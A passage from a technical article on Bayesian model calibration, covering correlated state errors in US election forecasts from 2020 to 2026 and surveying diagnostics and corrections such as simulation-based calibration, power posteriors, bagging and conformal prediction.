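A simplified example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 50 states of equal size each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the errors in any two states have correlation ρ. The national error then has a standard deviation of 3√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/50) points. Suppose also that Biden's forecast vote share is 54 percent and he needs 51.7 percent to win the Electoral College.

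| Correlation between states | Standard deviation of national error | Biden's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 points | over 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 points | 93% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 points | 86% |
| 0.75 | 2.6 points | 81% |

The forecast for each state is the same in all four rows. For the 2024 election, Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) found that ignoring the correlations could change a candidate's forecast chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

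Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, describe how implausible predictions can expose wrong correlations between states in a forecast. The Economist's model at one point gave Biden a 99 percent chance of winning the popular vote. The modellers thought this too high, fixed bugs and raised the correlations between states, but the figure fell only to 98 percent. The paper also criticises the rival forecast from FiveThirtyEight, which is not Bayesian. That forecast gave Trump a 30 percent chance of losing the election even if he won California, one of the most Democratic states. This suggested that its correlations were too low and that it had compensated by making its forecasts for individual states too wide.

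#### 2020 and 2024

Shortly before the 2020 election, the modellers tested The Economist's model on the three previous elections. According to *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast*, nearly 10 percent of the 150 state results fell outside the 95 percent intervals, and a couple missed by three or four standard deviations. Error distributions with heavier tails helped only a little. A reader who checked the code found a mistake and calculated even worse calibration, but Morris, one of the modellers, believed the published figures were right.

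The final forecast gave Biden a 97 percent chance of winning. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, reports 95 percent intervals of 51.5 to 57.3 percent for his share of the two-party vote and 259 to 415 for his electoral votes. He won with about 52 percent of the two-party vote and 306 electoral votes. Both results fell within their intervals, but his vote share was near the bottom.

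*Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election* (Gelman and Morris, 2020) reports that the state forecasts missed by about 2.5 points on average. Fortune (2020) found that nearly all the errors in polls and models that year underestimated Trump. Gelman and Morris thought the coverage of their state intervals was not too bad but called it a matter of luck, since all 50 intervals would have contained the result if Biden had done slightly better and many would have missed if he had done slightly worse. They also noted that adding two points to Hillary Clinton's 2016 share in each state would have predicted the results about as well, although nobody knew in advance that two was the right number.

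In 2024 The Economist gave Kamala Harris a 56 percent chance of winning (The Postrider, *How Did the 2024 Postrider Election Model Hold Up?*), and 538 (2024) gave her 50 percent and Trump 49 percent. Trump won all seven swing states and 312 electoral votes. Before the vote, Morris, by then at 538, had pointed out that a repeat of the 2020 polling error would produce exactly this result. In *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, Gelman (2025) answered critics who said forecasters had predicted a close result and missed a sweep. He argued that an even chance of winning does not imply a close count.

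The correlations explain why a sweep was plausible. If each of the seven states had been an independent coin toss, Trump's chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 128. With each state still at even odds, but with normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of states, it would have been 1 in 8.

#### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares the final forecasts. The Economist gave Democrats a 92 or 93 percent chance of winning the House and about a 50 percent chance of winning the Senate. Morris's new model, FiftyPlusOne, gave them 98 and 79 percent. For the Senate, FiftyPlusOne's Brier score was therefore 0.04 and The Economist's was 0.25. If Republicans had kept the Senate, FiftyPlusOne would have scored 0.62 and The Economist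 still 0.25. The most confident forecaster always gets the best score when the favourites win both contests, so this ranking is almost no evidence of calibration. Morris also reports that his model's calibration across individual seats was better than average, but he was grading his own forecasts two days after the election.

The polls again missed mostly in one direction, this time by underestimating Democrats. In *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, Stevenson (2026) compared five pollsters in six Senate races rated as toss-ups. Democrats won all six, and every polling miss of more than five points understated their support. In Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris estimated that Democrats would win about 50 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in recent presidential years, and 54 if they missed as in 2018 and 2022. They ended up with 56. Comparing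 forecasters does not remove this shared error. As Fisher (2026) pointed out on election day in *US midterms 2026*, the models and betting markets all relied directly or indirectly on polls and their past errors.

#### Why so few elections say little

Gelman and colleagues give the example of ten independent events, each forecast at 70 percent. Even if the forecasts are calibrated, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine events would be unsurprising. Suppose a forecaster always gives the favourite in a presidential election a 90 percent chance, but favourites win only 80 percent of the time. A standard significance test would need about 85 elections to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, which would take 340 years at one election every four years.

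Counting states separately adds less evidence than the number of states suggests, because their polling errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the average error across 50 states varies about as much as the average across two independent states. Congressional races add more cases, but they share errors too, and many are easy to call. Split Ticket (2024) picked the winner in 513 of 525 federal contests in 2024, or 97.7 percent. That figure does not show whether candidates given a 70 percent chance won 70 percent of the time.

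A longer record might not settle the question either. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood warn that the relationship between polls and election results can drift over time, so forecasts calibrated in past elections may not be in the next one.

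## Checks and corrections, and how well they have worked

No single check detects every fault in a Bayesian model, and the most rigorous test of the computation cannot detect a wrong likelihood. Several corrections restore the stated coverage in simulations, but usually only for one chosen parameter or on average over future cases. Most of them change the width of a distribution without fixing the faulty model.

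### Which check finds which fault

| Check | What the analyst compares | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior predictive check | Data simulated from the prior, with general knowledge | Absurd priors | Plausible but wrong priors |
| Posterior predictive check | Data simulated from the fitted model, with the real data | Features that the model cannot reproduce | Faults that do not affect the chosen feature |
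| Held-out reliability curve | Forecasts, with new outcomes | Miscalibrated predictions | Wrong intervals for parameters, and the cause of any error |
| Pareto-k diagnostic | An approximation, with the exact posterior | Approximations that are too narrow | Undiscovered peaks, and a wrong prior or likelihood |
| Simulation-based calibration | Known parameters, with posteriors from simulated data | Errors in computation | A wrong prior or likelihood |

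In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from each draw, and looks for results that could not happen. The wide prior on log-odds described earlier would fail, because it makes most simulated patients almost certain to have the disease or almost certain not to. The check needs no real data, but it needs a proper prior, since nobody can simulate from a prior with infinite total weight.

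A posterior predictive check simulates new data sets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the same feature of the real data. For the hospital whose daily admissions have a mean of 5 and a variance of 10, 100 days of counts simulated from a Poisson model have a ratio of variance to mean of about 1, give or take 0.14. The real ratio is about 2, so the model fails the check. A check of the mean would not reveal the problem, because the analyst fitted the model to that mean. With a normal model, a known standard deviation and a flat prior, a check of the mean can never fail, because the simulated averages centre exactly on the observed average and half of them exceed it whatever the data.

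A held-out reliability curve shows the combined effect of all faults on predictions, so it is the most relevant check for a forecaster. However, it does not detect errors that cancel each other. It is also a weak check on parameters, since mean-field predictions can be well calibrated while the parameter intervals are much too narrow.

Yuling Yao and colleagues proposed the Pareto-k diagnostic for variational fits in 2018. The analyst draws parameters from the approximation and divides the exact posterior density by the approximate density at each draw. The unknown constant in the posterior does not matter, because it multiplies every ratio equally. If the approximation is too narrow, a few draws in its tails have very large ratios. The analyst then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest ratios and estimates its shape parameter k, which is higher when the ratios have a heavier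 tail. Yao and colleagues regard a variational fit with k above 0.7 as unreliable.

For the mean-field approximation to two normal parameters with correlation ρ, k approaches ρ as the number of draws grows. The approximation therefore fails the test at a correlation of 0.9 but passes at 0.6, even though its 95 percent intervals at 0.6 contain only 88 percent of the posterior probability. An approximation that fits one of two distant peaks also passes, because its draws almost never reach the other peak.

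### Simulation-based calibration

In 2018 Sean Talts and colleagues turned the proof that credible intervals have the right average coverage into a test of software. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the likelihood at that value.
3. Run the software on the simulated data to get, for example, 99 independent posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below θ. This rank is a whole number from 0 to 99.
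5. Repeat the first four steps about 1,000 times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct, θ is one more draw from the posterior for its data set, so it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the histogram is flat apart from random variation. A U-shaped histogram means the posteriors are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are shifted. For a mean-field approximation to two parameters with correlation 0.9, about 29 percent of the ranks would fall in the lowest tenth and another 29 percent in the highest.

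The test data come from the model, so the test cannot show whether the model fits real data. Software that computes the hospital's Poisson posterior exactly will pass, although the intervals are far too narrow for the real admissions. Software that ignores the data and returns the prior will also pass if the test ranks only θ. Modrák and colleagues showed that ranking a quantity that also depends on the data, such as the likelihood, can expose this error.

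A broad prior wastes much of the test on parameter values that the real data rule out. Säilynoja and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with posterior simulation-based calibration. They draw θ from the posterior for the real data, simulate a second data set from it, and then compute a posterior from both data sets together. The first posterior acts as the prior for the second, so the ranks are again uniform if the computation is right. The drawback, as Cai, Greengard and colleagues point out in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026), is that the method tests a somewhat different posterior from the one the analyst will report.

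### One learning rate for the whole posterior

SafeBayes chooses w, the learning rate of a power posterior, by how well the model predicts. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, instead choose it so that credible regions have the intended coverage.

Analysts can tune w, the power to which the likelihood is raised, by treating the observed data as the whole population and the estimate from those data as the true value. They resample the data with replacement to make, say, 200 new data sets, and compute a 95 percent credible region from each at a trial value of w. If fewer than 95 percent of the regions contain the original estimate, they lower w, and if more do, they raise it. When an analyst assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 4, the right w for the mean is 1/4.

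Syring and Martin tested the method on regressions for a quantile of the outcome. With 100 or 400 observations, coverage was 95 percent for both coefficients. Four other methods had coverage of 95 to 98 percent, but all gave longer intervals. The main drawback is computing time, since every trial value of w needs a posterior for every resampled data set. With 100 observations, a desktop computer running the resamples in parallel took less than five seconds. For a model that takes an hour to fit, 200 resamples would take more than eight days per trial value without parallel computing.

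Simon Lyddon, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker published a quicker rule in 2019. It uses the curvature H and the score variance J from the sandwich formula:

w = tr(H J⁻¹ H) / tr(H),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This makes the total precision of the power posterior equal to the total precision implied by the sandwich variance. With one parameter, w is H/J, which is 1/4 for hospital counts with a variance four times the mean. That is the correct value.

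With several parameters, the rule can make coverage worse. In the earlier example, an analyst fits a normal distribution to exponential waiting times, and her intervals cover the mean 95 percent of the time and the variance 67 percent of the time. The rule gives w = 1.5, which narrows both sets of intervals and lowers their coverage to 89 and 58 percent. The estimates of the mean and variance are strongly correlated in exponential data, and a diagonal entry of a precision matrix gives the precision one estimate would have if the other parameter were known.

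No other single w would be right for both parameters. Syring and Martin describe a similar problem in a spatial model with a simplified likelihood that treats all pairs of observations as independent. Their method gave w = 0.015, which produced the right width for the mean but was somewhat too cautious for the variance. The simplified posterior was roughly circular and the exact one was elliptical, so stretching the simplified posterior equally in every direction could not make them match. An analyst can choose a separate w for each parameter, but then no longer has one joint distribution for all of them.

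### Posteriors with the sandwich variance

Frazier, Drovandi and Kohn (2023), in *Calibrated Generalized Bayesian Inference*, avoid this problem by giving each direction its own width. For a single parameter θ, let m(θ) be the average slope of the log-likelihood over the n observations, and let W(θ) be the sample variance of the individual slopes. Their posterior is proportional to

prior × W(θ)^(−1/2) × exp(−n m(θ)² / 2W(θ)).

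The average slope m(θ) is zero at the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂. Near θ̂, m(θ) is approximately −H(θ − θ̂) and W(θ) is approximately J, so the exponent is approximately −nH²(θ − θ̂)²/(2J). This is the exponent of a normal distribution with variance J/(nH²), the sandwich variance. With several parameters, m becomes a vector and W a matrix, and the same argument holds.

Frazier and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 100 observations each from a regression with two predictors. The standard model assumes constant noise, but in half of the experiment the noise grew with the size of the predictors. The table gives the coverage of 95 percent intervals for the two slopes.

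| Method | Constant noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard posterior | 94.5% and 94.6% | 87.1% and 87.2% |
| New posterior | 95.1% and 95.8% | 96.3% and 97.0% |
| Normal distribution with the sandwich variance | 92.7% and 93.2% | 91.3% and 92.8% |
| Model with the right form of noise | 94.8% and 95.1% | 94.5% and 95.4% |

The third row shows the correction that Müller analysed. It relies on the posterior being close to normal, which may explain its lower coverage in small samples. The new posterior needs only ordinary MCMC, with no resampling. But when the noise varied, the new posterior's intervals were about 20 percent wider than those from the model with the right form of noise, so finding that model would have been even better.

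The loss of precision can be much larger. In a test on a count distribution whose likelihood is hard to compute, Frazier and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a more convenient loss function. Coverage was about right, but the average posterior variance of one parameter was more than six times that of the exact posterior. With the same loss function and a learning rate tuned by the bootstrap, the variance was less than three times the exact value. The theory also assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the amount of data grows.

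### Averaging over resampled data

A bagged posterior averages the posteriors from many bootstrap resamples of the data. Its variance is the sum of the ordinary posterior variance and the variance of the posterior mean between resamples. The second term is approximately the sandwich variance, so bagging automatically adjusts the variance when the likelihood is wrong.

Bagging also counts some of the uncertainty twice. If the model is right, the two parts of the bagged variance are equal, so the total is twice what it should be, and 95 percent intervals contain the true value 99.4 percent of the time. For hospital counts with a variance four times the mean, the bagged variance is 5 units instead of the correct 4, and coverage is 97.2 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the ordinary posterior. Making each resample twice as large as the original data set would halve the bagged variance,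 which gives exact coverage when the model is right but only 88 percent for the hospital counts. Each resample also needs its own posterior, which Huggins and Miller, who developed the theory, acknowledge as the main drawback.

Bagging takes less computation with martingale posteriors, which replace the prior and likelihood with a rule for predicting the next observation. The analyst uses the rule to simulate a long sequence of future observations, adding each one to the data before predicting the next. She then computes the quantity of interest, such as a median, from the completed data set. Repeating the simulation many times gives a distribution for that quantity without MCMC.

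Frazier and Wang (2026) show in *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* that coverage can be anywhere from almost zero to 100 percent, depending on the prediction rule. In a regression example from *Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026), 95 percent sets contained the true value 78.5 percent of the time. Their remedy is to start each simulated future from a different bootstrap resample. This requires no extra simulation, because the method already needs many simulated futures. They prove that the resulting sets are conservative in large samples, provided the rule leads to the right value of the quantity being estimated.

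That condition matters because bagging widens the distribution without moving its centre. Suppose the rule uses a normal distribution to predict waiting times that are actually exponential with a mean of 1. The simulated futures then have a median of about 1, while the true median is 0.69. With enough data, the intervals will exclude the true median with or without bagging.

### Correcting an approximation

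Liu and Li use the learning rate to correct variational posteriors. They split the data in half and compute an estimate from the first half. They then resample the second half many times, compute a variational interval from each resample, and choose the learning rate at which 95 percent of the intervals contain the estimate from the first half. They prove that the final intervals have the right coverage in large samples for any one chosen quantity, and say this is the first such guarantee for variational inference. In simulations with mixture models, coverage reached the stated level, while standard variational intervals did worse.

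A grid of 20 values of w with 200 resamples each would take about 4,000 variational fits. These can run in parallel, and the analyst can reuse the stored results for other quantities. But the right w depends on the quantity. For two parameters with correlation 0.9, w = 0.19 corrects the mean-field interval for either parameter, but the interval for their sum has 84 percent coverage at that value and needs w = 0.1. The interval for the difference is already too wide at w = 1 and would need w = 1.9, which is outside the range Liu and Li allow.

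Cai and colleagues instead use simulation-based calibration to make the correction. For each simulated data set, they divide the difference between the true parameter and the approximate posterior mean by the approximate standard deviation. If the approximation is right, these z-scores have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 2.5, they make the approximate posterior for the real data 2.5 times as wide.

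They tried this on a hierarchical model of test coaching in eight schools, a standard teaching example. The method widened a variational posterior for the average effect by a factor of 2.48, and its 95 percent intervals then had 95.8 percent coverage. Near-exact posteriors were only about twice as wide as the variational ones. The larger factor was needed because the variational posteriors were also off-centre, by an amount that varied between data sets. The intervals therefore have the right coverage on average over the prior, but any particular interval may be off-centre. The method also assumes that the model is correct, while Liu and Li's resampling does not need data simulated from the model.

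### Posteriors that aim at prediction

Correcting the width of a posterior does little for predictions from a wrong model, because the posterior still narrows around a single parameter value. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change what the posterior optimises. The ordinary posterior minimises the average log loss of individual parameter values plus the divergence from the prior. Theirs averages the predictions first and then takes the log loss, so it minimises

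−Σ log p_Q(xᵢ) + KL(Q ‖ prior),

where p_Q is the average of the model's predictions over the distribution Q. This is the loss of the mixture from Masegosa's argument, without his variational approximation. McLatchie and colleagues also allow other proper scores and a learning rate.

With enough data, Q approaches the best mixture of the model's members. For the analyst who assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2, that mixture is the true distribution, so the coverage of her 95 percent predictive intervals approaches 95 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for the ordinary posterior. If the model is right, Q narrows around the true parameter, as the ordinary posterior does.

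McLatchie and colleagues prove that predictions become calibrated in this way whenever some mixture of the model's members reproduces the truth. In one test, the regression slope was 2 for a random half of the cases and −2 for the rest. Describing such data requires a mixture of two slopes, and the new posterior put its weight around both. When no mixture reproduces the truth, the new posterior's predictions will generally remain miscalibrated, but they are still better than the ordinary posterior's if mixing helps at all.

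Q is harder to compute than an ordinary posterior, and there is no simple rule for updating it when a new observation arrives. Unlike a wide posterior, a wide Q means that different parameter values suit different parts of the data. It stays wide even if θ* is known exactly, so it cannot replace an interval around a treatment effect.

White and colleagues tested prediction-oriented inference on a simulation of a contaminant moving through porous ground. The method gave better predictive uncertainty than standard inference, and less biased parameter estimates when they also allowed for errors in the physical equations. Applications like this often have no formula for the predictive density of the data, so the analyst has to estimate it by running a slow simulator many times.

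A large difference between the two posteriors also suggests that the model is wrong. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a formal test. They also apply an informal version to seismic tomography, which maps the ground from the travel times of earthquake waves. Standard checks are difficult there because each new posterior requires solving a wave equation many times, and neighbouring measurements are too dependent to make good held-out data. Comparing the two posteriors by eye distinguished a correct model from ones with the sensors in the wrong places. The comparison can miss a wrong model, however, because it relies on a mixture predicting better than any single member.

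#### Stacking

Stacking applies the same idea to a short list of models. The analyst weights the models so that their combined forecast has the best log score on observations left out of the fitting.

In Yang and Zhu's coin example, one model puts the chance of heads at 40 percent and the other at 60 percent. After 516 heads in 1,000 tosses, the Bayesian forecast for the next toss moves to 60 percent. Stacking gives the 60 percent model a weight of only 0.58 and forecasts 51.6 percent. But if the coin landed heads 70 percent of the time, no weighting of these two models could forecast more than 60 percent.

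Leaving out each observation in turn would require one fit per observation, so analysts usually fit each model once and reweight its posterior draws to approximate the other fits. The Pareto-k diagnostic shows for which observations this reweighting is unreliable. With many models and few data, the weights used to combine the models can overfit.

#### Penalties during training

Some researchers add a penalty for miscalibration to a neural network's training objective. Jiayi Huang, Sangwoo Park and Osvaldo Simeone did this for variational Bayesian neural networks in 2023 and reported better calibration.

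A network that fits its training data perfectly, with confidence near 100 percent, looks calibrated on those data and receives almost no calibration penalty, however overconfident it is on new cases. Computing the penalty on separate data avoids this problem, but temperature scaling is a simpler way to use those data. A penalty based on the ECE is also not a proper score, so the network can reduce it by making less informative predictions. The analyst must choose the penalty's weight, and the result no longer approximates the original model's posterior.

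### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees the average coverage of prediction intervals without assuming that the model is right. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. On nine held-out patients, its errors, ignoring their direction, are

0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12 days.

An 80 percent interval uses the held-out error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is 0.8 times one more than the number of held-out patients, rounded up if it is not a whole number. With nine held-out patients, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The eighth smallest error is 8 days, so the interval for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus 8 days.

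This works because the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the smallest eight. The argument requires only that the ten patients are exchangeable, so a bad model gives wide intervals but not wrong coverage. If patients change over time, the guarantee no longer holds.

The 80 percent is also an average over sets of held-out patients. When each set has only nine patients, the coverage of the resulting rule varies between sets with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With 999 patients per set, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

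Coverage can be uneven between kinds of patient. Suppose prediction errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 day for the 90 percent of patients who are routine and 5 days for the rest, who are complicated. With plenty of held-out data, the 90 percent conformal interval is the prediction plus or minus 2.1 days. It covers 96 percent of routine patients but only 32 percent of complicated ones.

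A Bayesian model can supply the relative widths of the intervals. Suppose its predictive standard deviations are 0.5 days for routine patients and 2.5 days for complicated ones, both half the correct size. Its own 90 percent intervals then cover 59 percent of each group. The analyst divides each held-out error by the model's standard deviation for that patient before ranking. The 90th percentile of these scaled errors is 3.3, so the intervals become plus or minus 1.6 days for routine patients and 8.2 days for complicated ones, which gives 90 percent coverage in both groups.

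In this combination, the conformal step corrects the overall scale and the Bayesian model decides which cases get wider intervals. If the model's relative widths are wrong, coverage is still right on average but not within each group. To correct coverage within groups, the analyst can run a separate conformal calculation for each one, if each has enough held-out patients. The groups cannot be made smaller indefinitely. In 2014 Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved that no method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution of the data, while keeping the average interval length finite.

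Edwin Fong and Chris Holmes (2021) showed how to avoid holding out data. For each possible value of the new outcome, their method adds the new case to the data and ranks all the cases by their posterior predictive density. It reweights existing posterior draws instead of refitting the model each time.

Conformal prediction applies to outcomes that people eventually observe. It cannot give an interval for a treatment's true effect, because there are no held-out true effects to measure errors against.

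### The dispute over recalibration

One objection to all these corrections is that they are incoherent. Dawid raised this problem for forecasters who adjust their probabilities after a bad record, and it also applies to most of the newer methods. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive in one batch or two, but the posteriors of Frazier and colleagues and of McLatchie and colleagues generally depend on how the data are split.

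The usual reply is that coherence is worth preserving only if someone believes the model. Frazier and colleagues quote Donald Rubin's aim of being "Bayesian in principle and calibrated to the real world in practice". An analyst who chose a Poisson likelihood for convenience does not hold the beliefs it implies, so she loses little by departing from them.

A more practical objection is that recalibration can hide a model that needs improving. Suppose the hospital with a mean of 5 admissions and a variance of 10 corrects its posterior with the sandwich variance. Its intervals for the mean are then right, but the Poisson model still puts the probability of more than 10 admissions in a day at 1.4 percent. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common model for clustered counts, the true probability is 5.9 percent. Switching to that distribution would correct both the intervals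 and the forecasts.

That is a good reason to look for a better model first, but the intervals still need correcting if the search fails. Some models, such as large climate or seismic simulators, take years to improve. The size of a correction can also help the analyst find a better model. A learning rate of 1/2 for the hospital's mean, for example, would mean that the estimate's variance is twice what the model implies, which suggests clustering. The danger is greatest when the analyst applies the correction without looking at its size.

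Researchers also disagree about which average a correction should target. Drawing test values from the posterior instead of the prior concentrates a test on parameter values that fit the real data, but Cai, Gelman and colleagues show that an exactly correct posterior fails such a test.

Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement with error variance 1 gives y = 1. The correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The test draws a value of θ from this posterior, uses it to simulate a new measurement, and computes a new posterior from the original prior and the new measurement alone. The prior again pulls the mean halfway to zero, so the new posterior's mean averages 0.25, while the drawn values of θ average 0.5. The test therefore shows a bias even though nothing is wrong.

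"Correcting" this bias would shift the posterior mean for the real data to 0.75 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.61. If the model is right, the new 95 percent interval contains θ only 89 percent of the time when y is 1, and 73 percent of the time when y is 3. Säilynoja and colleagues' test avoids the problem by keeping the original measurement in the second posterior, so that posterior's mean is (1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5 on average.

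Cai and colleagues consider the argument that the adjustment is useful because it shrinks estimates less towards the prior. Practitioners often want less shrinkage because they worry about coverage at the true parameter value. Cai and colleagues are not fully convinced, since they aimed to improve approximations to Bayesian inference and this adjustment makes exact inference worse. They see more promise in hierarchical models with many groups. If the data determine the centre and spread of the groups precisely, parameters drawn from the posterior for new groups are almost the same as draws from a correct prior, so a correct posterior should come close to passing the test.
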